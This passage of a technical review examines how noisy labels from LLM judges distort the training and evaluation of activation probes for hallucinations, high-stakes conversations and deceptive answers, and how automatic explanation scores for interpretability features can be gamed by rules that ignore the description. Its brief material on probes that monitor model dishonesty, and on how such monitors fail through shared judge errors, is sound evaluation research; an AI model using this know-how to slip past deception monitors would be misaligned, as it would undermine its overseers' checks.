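chance of a positive label = (1 − specificity) + J × chance of being a true positive

Under class-dependent noise, specificity and J are the same for every group. If J is above zero, the answers most likely to be false are also the most likely to be labeled "false". A probe that ranks answers by their chance of a "false" label therefore also gives the best possible ranking by truth. Uniform noise preserves the ranking too, because it is class-dependent noise with sensitivity equal to specificity.

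The judge's errors change the probe's probabilities. If the judge has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it labels a certainly false answer "false" 60% of the time and a certainly true one 10% of the time. A well-fitted probe will therefore give probabilities between 10% and 60%, and an answer with an even chance of being false will get 35%. The team should use reference labels to choose the cut-off, because a cut-off of 50% would miss many answers that are probably false.

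Item-dependent noise can reverse a probe's ranking of answers. Suppose a judge labels 90% of false answers "false", but also 30% of true answers that contain many dates and 5% of other true answers. A date-heavy answer with a 10% chance of being false gets a "false" label 36% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3). An answer without dates and with a 25% chance of being false gets one 26% of the time. The probe will learn to score the date-heavy answer as more likely to be false.

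*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under extra assumptions, a good ranking can still be learned from labels with item-dependent noise. For example, a judge may make most of its mistakes on borderline answers. If answers that are more likely to be false are still labeled "false" more often, these mistakes don't change the order of the answers.

### How label noise changes AUROC

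For class-dependent noise, a relation that goes back to Menon and colleagues (2015) links the AUROC measured on noisy labels to the true one:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here *a* is the share of positive labels that are correct, and *b* is the share of negative labels that should have been positive. The formula comes from comparing a random item labelled positive with a random item labelled negative. If both labels are right, the probability that the detector ranks the pair in the labelled order is its true AUROC. If both are wrong, the probability is one minus the true AUROC. If only one is wrong, both items belong to the same true class, so the probability is one half. Averaging over these cases gives the formula.

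For the judge with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, *a* is 0.60 and *b* is about 0.10 at a base rate of 20%. A perfect detector would therefore have a measured AUROC of about 0.75. Measured AUROC rises linearly with true AUROC, so the team can still use these labels to rank detectors, even though all the scores are too low.

The same applies to training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that the detector with the best AUROC on such labels also has the best AUROC on correct ones. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that researchers can find this detector without knowing the judge's error rates.

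Noise increases the amount of data needed. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives a bound on the trained detector's error that is proportional to 1/(*a* − *b*). Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving *a* − *b* roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same error bound. The judge in the example would need about four times as many labels as a fact-checker.

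### The limit implied by the audit

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that label errors limit the performance they can measure, but don't calculate the limit. The figures below combine their audit rates with the AUROC formula.

| Share of entities that are really hallucinated | Highest AUROC for a detector that knows the truth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.82 |
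| 50% | 0.82 |

At higher base rates the limit falls again, so even a perfect detector would score at most about 0.82 on labels with these error rates. The reported 0.90 means either the test labels were cleaner than the audit rates suggest, or the probe and Claude make some of the same errors.

The way the test counts missed errors supports the first explanation. Claude correctly labelled all 729 planted errors that coincided with one of its annotations, so the other 175 seem to have had no annotation at all. The long-answer test scores only annotated entities, so a missed error would be left out instead of counting as a wrong label. If wrongly flagged entities are the only label errors left, a perfect detector could reach 0.90 when at least 39% of the scored entities are really hallucinated. At that base rate, about 90% of the labels would be right. The human annotator's 84% agreement is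 lower, but with only 50 entities it doesn't rule this out.

A probe could also score 0.90 because it shares some of Claude's errors. A detector that copied all of Claude's labels would have a measured AUROC of 1.00, but at the audit's error rates its true AUROC would be only 0.82. A detector that always gave the correct label would have a measured AUROC of at most 0.82. A probe that has learned some of Claude's mistakes can score between 0.82 and 1.00.

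Obeso and colleagues partly tested whether probes had learned Sonnet's labelling mistakes. Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC of that model's probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923. It should have fallen if the probe had mainly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet. However, Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and may misjudge the same obscure facts, so the test provides little evidence about errors they share.

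Another experiment used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with stored answers, so its labels don't depend on Claude's web searches. The team stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score for any token went above 0.5. Without the probe, the model attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. These figures imply that the probe stopped about 83% of the wrong answers and about 55% of the right ones.

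The probe clearly detects some real errors, but it separates right from wrong answers much less well here than on the long answers. This may be partly because the questions are hard and a single suspicious token is enough to stop an answer. These results don't show how much of the 0.90 comes from clean labels and how much from shared errors, but human labels for a few hundred of the test entities could.

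### A measured case of shared errors

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how much shared errors can matter, using detectors that read text instead of activations. Annotators checked 3,224 model answers against the supplied documents they were based on. An LLM judge labelled the same answers and matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. The researchers then scored several detectors against three sets of test labels: the human labels, the judge's labels, and the human labels with 15% reversed at random. The table gives the accuracy of two detectors.

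| Test labels | LLM judge with worked examples | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 93.0% | 68.5% |
| Human, 15% reversed at random | 65.6% | 60.5% |

The two detectors are almost equally good on the human labels, but one appears nearly 25 points better on the LLM judge's labels. The detector with worked examples was apparently the same judge that produced the labels, with three examples added to its prompt, so it made many of the same mistakes. This is an extreme case, and a probe trained on a judge's labels will usually share fewer of its errors. Randomly reversing labels, by contrast, lowered both scores, so test labels of similar quality can make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

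### Training a probe on the model's own uncertainty

Researchers were already training probes on proxy labels before Obeso and colleagues did so. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which need no fact-checks at all. To calculate semantic entropy, the variation in meaning over repeated answers, researchers sample perhaps ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

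semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If the answers split five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten agree, it is zero. Sampling ten answers every time is expensive, so Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict the entropy from the model's activations on a single answer.

This method uses the model's uncertainty as the label, which is only a proxy for falsehood. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero, so the probe learns to treat that date as safe. This noise is item-dependent because the label fails on questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. More training data would make the probe better at predicting uncertainty but would not correct this error.

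Obeso and colleagues tested the entropy score as a baseline. Its AUROC was 0.81 on short trivia answers by Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.71 on long answers. The probes approximate this score and, according to the same paper, perform slightly worse than it does. They are still useful when nobody can afford labels, but they need to be tested against facts, like any other detector.

### What happens when researchers leave out ambiguous items

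Some researchers reduce label noise by dropping the items their labeller finds difficult. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, then rated the stakes of each one from 1 to 10 and gave a confidence level for the rating. The team removed examples that were rated 4 to 7 or had low confidence.

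GPT-4o also labelled the test data. The team took conversations and texts from six existing datasets, applied the same kind of filter and kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes items. The best probe design on Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on these test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on new GPT-4o examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 43% of the high-stakes items.

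To check the labels, members of the team rated 20 items from each dataset, with two people rating each item. Their high-or-low ratings matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time, while the two raters agreed with each other 77.6% of the time. If the raters erred independently and equally often, 77.6% agreement implies that each was wrong on about 13% of items. A perfect labeller would agree with them only 87% of the time, so GPT-4o did about as well as this check could measure.

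Agreement was lowest on prompts written to provoke harmful replies, many of which require cultural knowledge. GPT-4o matched the raters on 75% of these, and the raters matched each other on only 58%.

The human raters seem to have seen only items that survived the filter, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4o would label ambiguous conversations. McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probes may reproduce GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The probes may also have learned which words GPT-4o uses to express high stakes. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. In one hand-written test, a probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but didn't flag it once the team removed the word "emergency".

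Dropping ambiguous items raises a detector's measured performance even if the detector stays the same. Suppose 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives are clear, and the rest are ambiguous. The detector's AUROC depends on which kinds of item it compares:

| Pair of items | Share of all pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 36% | 97% |
| One clear, one ambiguous | 48% | 86% |
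| Both ambiguous | 16% | 65% |

The probe's AUROC is 0.87 over all the items and 0.97 if the team keeps only the clear ones. Part of this increase may be justified when the labels of ambiguous items are often wrong, but a deployed monitor has to score those conversations too.

Obeso and colleagues filtered their short trivia questions in a similar way. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. On these questions, the Llama-3.3-70B probe with adapters had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 on long answers. The filter probably explains some of this gap, because it removed the questions that the model got right only some of the time.

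Filtering ambiguous items out of the training data is often sensible, since it removes many wrong labels and the probe can still learn from clear examples. For the test set, the team should keep a random sample that includes the ambiguous items and have several people rate them. It can then report the AUROC with and without those items, and the share of the sample that filtering would have removed.

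### What more labels can buy

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. They measured each probe's error, *E* = 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error stops falling at a floor that depends on the model's size:

floor = *A* × *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. With *D* labels, the error is

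*E* = floor + (0.5 − floor) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

The first term is the error that no number of labels can remove. With no labels, the two terms add up to 0.5, which is chance level. The second term shrinks as the number of labels grows, and it shrinks faster for larger models. For probes that judged whether factual statements were true on the Qwen2.5 models, the fitted constants were *A* = 0.15, α = 0.22 and *B* = 3,400. They give these approximate values of AUROC:

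| Training labels | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

For the smaller model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels adds 0.18, while going from 100,000 to a million adds almost nothing. The fitted curve is typically off from the measured error by about 0.03, so small differences in the table aren't reliable. The constants also vary with the task, model family and probe design. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to small models and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

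The researchers in these experiments labeled the examples by how they built them. For instance, they took a true statement about which army someone served in and made it false by swapping in another army. Such labels contain few errors, so the laws describe how fast a probe learns from nearly clean data. A judge's class-dependent errors would slow learning, while its item-dependent errors could raise the floor.

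Other probes need far fewer examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. On Gemma-3-27B, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their final AUROC with 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many, and cutting their training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered their AUROC by up to 0.21.

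Checkervarty attributed the difference to how well probes generalize from one kind of example to another. Whatever the concept, probes made half their gain on a single kind of conversation, such as an unjustified refusal or a reply that contradicts its source, with about 7 to 11 examples of that kind. High-stakes probes trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, while instruction-following probes reached only 0.80. A team that monitors instruction-following should therefore generate many kinds of examples, but for high-stakes situations, training on one kind covers most of the others.

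Wu and Wei offer a likely reason why one study finds 80 examples nearly sufficient and the other finds gains up to 100,000. In many public safety datasets, the words alone reveal the label, and probes reach their best score with very few examples. Wu and Wei's own pairs share all or most of their wording, so the probe has to learn a harder distinction. Since GPT-4o's labels define the high-stakes test sets, the rapid learning on them also partly reflects how easily a probe can learn to predict GPT-4o's labels.

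For rare behaviours such as deception, positive examples are usually the scarce ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested the effect of this scarcity on probes for spam emails and for dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK) instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

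A language model can also write more positive examples. In the spam experiment, doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 with generated examples reduced performance, probably because the probes learned the writing model's style. For both tasks, the researchers kept only examples where the model seemed to know the right answer, which makes the tasks more favourable for probing.

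The extra negatives can take very little work to label. If 1% of a model's ordinary answers are deceptive, a team can label them all honest and be wrong on only 1%. With verified positives, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.01, so a perfect detector would still score 0.995. The formula assumes that the verified positives are typical of the deceptive answers mislabeled as honest, which may not hold if the team found the verified ones because they were obvious.

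### Why the test set needs reference labels most

Suppose the team can fact-check 500 of its 100,000 answers, and the judge's labels are wrong on 16% of answers. Adding the 500 checks to the training data would correct about 80 of the 16,000 wrong labels, which would barely change the probe. If the team uses them as the test set instead, every test label will come from a fact-check. With about 100 false answers among the 500, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 from one at 0.82.

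Chen and colleagues' experiments on hallucination detectors support training on proxy labels but testing on human ones. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on an LLM judge's labels instead of human labels, its accuracy on the human test labels fell from 72.7% to 70.1%, even though about a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Using the same judge's labels for testing changed the apparent accuracy of the detector with worked examples by 19 points. The paper's introduction states that item-dependent noise significantly harms training, unlike random noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two.

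A team can also learn more from a test set by choosing items that can reveal errors the probe and the judge share. Fact-checking items where the two disagree shows which is right. Shared errors can only appear where they agree, so the team also has to fact-check some of those items and weight the results from each group by the group's size. If the fact-checker often finds both wrong on, say, answers with many dates, the team knows which training labels to fix.

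Choosing whether to use verified positives for training or testing is harder when the team has only a handful. With 1 to 10 positives, each additional one noticeably improves the probe, and Tyagi and Heimersheim set none aside for tuning their main probes. But a test with ten positives is very imprecise. If the probe catches seven of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 40% to 89%. The team can use cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the positives and testing on the rest, so that every positive is used for both. The estimate still depends on ten cases, so the team should report the interval with it.

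## Automatic scores for explanations of neurons and features

An explanation score measures how well the description of a neuron or feature predicts its activity. If a feature responds to names of fruit, a model given the description "names of fruit" should be able to predict where the feature will be active in a new text. Running the network on that text shows whether the prediction was right.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

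Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach for language models. Their method is called simulation:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron is active, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10.
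3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, over all the tokens together.

Some of the scoring passages are random and others are those that activate the neuron most strongly, because random passages alone would contain very few tokens that activate it. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and the scores were low on average. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, gives a mean of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

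Simulation can reward a description that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description is just "the word stop". In ten passages of 20 tokens that each contain one "don't stop", it predicts activity on exactly the right ten tokens, so the correlation is 1.00 if the feature is equally active on all of them. Adding ten random passages without the word leaves the correlation at 1.00, but adding ten passages that each mention a bus stop lowers it to 0.70. The test therefore catches the mistake only if it includes near misses, which are rare in random text.

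*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the predicted activations with yes-or-no questions. A sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on almost every token, so most of the information is in whether a feature is active at all. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that includes the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

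The new tasks are also cheaper. The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation requires probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release. Writing the descriptions costs much less than scoring them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing them at $200 for a million features, while scoring them by detection would cost $5,880 at these prices.

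The passages used to write a description also affect its score. Descriptions written only from the strongest activations were concise and specific but often missed weaker activations. Testing only on the strongest activations would not have shown this, so Paulo and colleagues tested each description on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range, plus 100 passages on which the feature was inactive.

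Balanced tests like this one hide the effect of the base rate, which is very low for features. If a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, a description with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, but fewer than 1% of the passages it matches in ordinary text activate the feature.

### Agreement with human ratings

Bills and colleagues had people evaluate the simulations. According to Bau Lab, larger models made better simulators but had not reached human performance.

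Paulo and colleagues compared five automatic scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Raters saw a description and a passage and chose one of four answers, ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. The researchers averaged each description's ratings over at least five passages.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
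| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal: does the description make activating passages easier to predict? | 0.34 |
| Embedding: are the description and the passage similar in a small text model? | 0.32 |

With only 81 descriptions, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The wording of the answers suggests that the human raters saw only activating passages, so their ratings may also favour broad descriptions, as in the studies that showed raters only a neuron's top images.

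The automatic scores don't fully agree with each other either. On 800 descriptions, fuzzing correlated most strongly with simulation, since both depend on finding the active tokens. Detection correlated significantly less with simulation, and surprisal agreed least with the other scores.

Simulation was first used with neurons, and the other scores were designed for features. All of them test only what activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore also scored descriptions of how strengthening a feature changes the model's output. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure.

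In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score explanations of a feature's input, its output and the connection between them. For example, one feature is active on words about cats and makes words such as "cute" more likely. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated how well descriptions explained the connection. Two researchers who hadn't seen its ratings scored 40 of the features. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with DeepSeek on only 80.4% of these decisions in a larger set. That is just compatible with the 92.5%, which has an interval of 80% to 97% because it is based on only 40 features.

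### Image models, where the human data came first

For image models, researchers collected human data before they built an automatic score. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured whether people could predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, with no written description, then picked which of two new images activated it more. The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, where guessing gives 50%. Larger models and larger training sets didn't improve accuracy. The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, and accuracy fell sharply when the two new images were less extreme.

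The experiment cost $12,000, or about $16 per unit, according to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, testing every feature of an autoencoder with 16,384 features would cost over $250,000. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a measure of visual similarity. Their program picks whichever new image is closer to one of the nine strongly activating images. It predicted the human choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of one network, ResNet-50, and did worse in later layers. They then sensibly restricted most of their analysis to an early layer, but they used a version of the network trained on a different set of images, for which they had no human answers.

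In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used visual similarity in place of human choices. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that this score correlates with the human results. The score differed between models mainly because of a minority of units that were very hard to interpret.

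Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the human task. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another model, ViT-B/32. People could still use the least activating images to rule out one of the answers. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own, which reverses their order. The sampling error in the two baselines is about 3 points, so the reversal is uncertain, but a 3-point lead on the original task clearly means little. An automatic score that matches these human answers may partly predict how easily people can eliminate the wrong image.

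In their replacement task, participants see images that activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it is active. They then either click where they expect it to be active in a new image or describe it in their own words, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. The study covered about 6,000 features in six vision models. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. A click score of 50 is chance level.

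| Model | Click score | Similarity of different people's descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The foundation models all did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor reference label.

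This study still relies on proxies to score the human answers. The clicks were scored against heatmaps, which are estimates, and CLIP, one of the six models under test, judged whether descriptions matched the images. Colin and colleagues repeated the click scoring with another kind of heatmap and the matching with six other models in place of CLIP, and got broadly similar results. The 13,400 responses average about two per feature, which is enough to compare models but not to judge a particular feature.

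### Scores without the description

A similar flaw affects automatic scores for language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines how well a simple rule that ignores the description can do on these tests.

Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features and the results of scoring them. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, Chen collected 1,001 fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Each feature had 20 passages that activated it and 5 that didn't. The passages were 17 tokens long, and the software had cut the activating ones around the token with the highest activation. In 91.3% of the activating passages, that token was the ninth, in the centre.

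One rule gives a yes if the centre token is marked. Another gives a yes if the number of marks differs from the number the software puts on non-activating passages. Chen also tested both rules on 27 newer runs for features of Gemma 2 2B, where the passages were longer and the highest activation could be anywhere in the passage. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Rule or scorer | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
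|---|---|---|
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |

Neuronpedia had kept the models' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version had run. In activating passages, the code marks every token with at least 30% of the highest activation. In non-activating passages, it marks a set number of tokens at random positions, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks always fall in the same places and almost never in the centre.

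If Chen inferred the wrong seed, only the positions of the marks in the non-activating passages would change. With those positions drawn at random, the centre rule's balanced accuracy drops to 0.880 on average. These passages have 3.6 marks on average, so random placement would mark the centre of about one in five. The rule's accuracy is still above the language models' 0.838, but it beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule based on the number of marks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

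The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating passages. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on passages that Chen built with the code. The software also uses the same seed to draw the passages for writing a description and those for testing it, so 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature were also used to write its description.

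Simulation has a different weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this rule. But the result shows that a simulator can earn a fairly high score by recognising which passages activate a neuron, without locating the active tokens. The score can be split into two parts:

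*r* = *r*<sub>w</sub> √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*<sub>b</sub> η η̂

Here *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation within passages, *r*<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between passage averages, and η² and η̂² are the shares of the variance in the actual and predicted activations that lie between passages. A scorer that predicts only each passage's average correctly can reach an overall correlation of η, which was 0.288 on these neurons.

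That such rules exist doesn't show that the language models used them. A model without training on these passages has little chance to learn that the ninth token matters. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 passages in which the centre rule gave the wrong answer and compared three language models on them. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked centre. They were somewhat more accurate on features where the number of marks was informative, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models might have used the number of marks, or both the models and a rule that counts marks might do better on features with sharp activations.

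Chen also found no evidence that the flaw changes the order of the features. In a test planned in advance, a commercial model called Jev scored 49 features by simulation, once on the stored passages and once on ordinary text cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on the stored passages had a lower correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that predicts activity only on the centre token. By the preset criterion, this didn't count as harm to the ranking. On simulated data, however, the test consistently detected a problem only when the position of the peak made up at least 70% of the mixture that produced the scores, so it could have missed smaller changes in the order.

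### Two controls for an explanation score

Chen proposes two controls. In the first, the scorer receives another feature's description, and its score should fall sharply. In the second, the scorer has to beat the best rule that ignores both the description and the text, on the same passages.

The table applies the second control to simulation scores from Jev and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scorer or rule | Stored passages | Text cut at random positions |
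|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Predict activity on the centre token only | 0.720 | 0.003 |

Both models score higher on the stored passages than on the randomly cut text, but they lose to the rule on the stored passages and easily beat it on the cut text. They also pass the first control on the cut text, where shuffling the descriptions reduces their scores to 0.013 and 0.019. A stricter baseline, which uses the true activations to find the best single position for each feature, scores 0.171. Jev beats this baseline for 38 of the 49 features, but Llama beats it for only 25, which is no better than chance.

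Another experiment shows why one control is not enough. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages and descriptions to predict which tokens are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. When the first model was given shuffled descriptions, it kept only 31% of its score, which on its own would suggest that it got most of its information from the descriptions. But the wrong descriptions had made its predictions worse, so this control underestimated how well a model could predict without any description. On randomly cut text, the first model's score with the right descriptions fell to 0.193.

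Chen suggests fixing the fuzzing test by copying the marks for each non-activating passage from a random activating one. The number and position of the marks would then carry no information about the answer. Chen proves this but does not build such a test.

### High scores for random networks and inaccurate descriptions

A score can also pass both controls without showing that the network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' explanation scores were similar to those of features from trained models.

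The descriptions in such cases may well be accurate. Even a random network has to treat different words differently, so one of its features may be active only on the word "the", and a description of that pattern will predict the feature well. Shuffling the descriptions would lower the score, as it should, but we can't conclude from the score that the feature plays a part in something the model learned to do. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

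Descriptions with high scores can also be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons for which GPT-4 had scored its own descriptions highest, treating each description as a claim about which texts activate the neuron. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the texts that fit a description did not activate the neuron. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the activations. Selecting the top-scoring neurons probably favoured some whose scores were high by luck.

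Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to represent the concepts in their descriptions. They found no evidence that it does.

### Descriptions in other languages and scripts

An explanation score applies only to the kind of text used to compute it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing the words, so a feature, such as one that responds to political leaders, should respond equally in both.

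Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions referred to meaning instead of spelling or language. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
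|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian Latin. Karne suggests that this is because the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, since Serbian is rare on the web and more of it is in the Latin alphabet. In a manual check of some of the missed features, the descriptions mostly fit the passages used to write them, so an ordinary score would not reveal the problem.

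The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably overstated, because Karne selected the features for being active in English and Russian. The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this problem. But Karne recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as missing may have been active earlier in the sentence. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the missing one.

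### Comparing methods, ranking features and trusting one description

Explanation scores are most useful for comparing two methods of writing descriptions. If the same model scores both methods on the same passages, any rule it uses that ignores the descriptions helps both equally, and averaging over several hundred features removes most of the random error. Comparing scores from different papers is much less reliable. Chen cites van der Ben and colleagues' finding that settings such as the choice of text affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. A team that wants to compare autoencoders should score them all with the same procedure and include one trained on a network with random weights.

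Rankings of features are less reliable. If the scores and ratings are roughly bell-shaped, fuzzing's rank correlation of 0.69 means it puts two randomly chosen features in the same order as the human ratings about 75% of the time. That is good enough to set aside the worst descriptions or choose which features a person should read first, but not to reliably separate the tenth-best feature from the thirtieth. To estimate what share of its descriptions are accurate, the team can have people rate a random sample and use prediction-powered inference to correct the average score.

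A score is weak evidence for trusting a single description. In the stored runs for GPT-2 small, each feature had only five non-activating passages, so changing the verdict on one of them changes the feature's balanced accuracy by 10 points. It is also hard to use scores to choose between two descriptions of the same feature. In another of Chen's tests, the best-scoring description differed between the stored passages and the randomly cut text for 29% of features, but it also differed between two halves of the same set 25% to 31% of the time.

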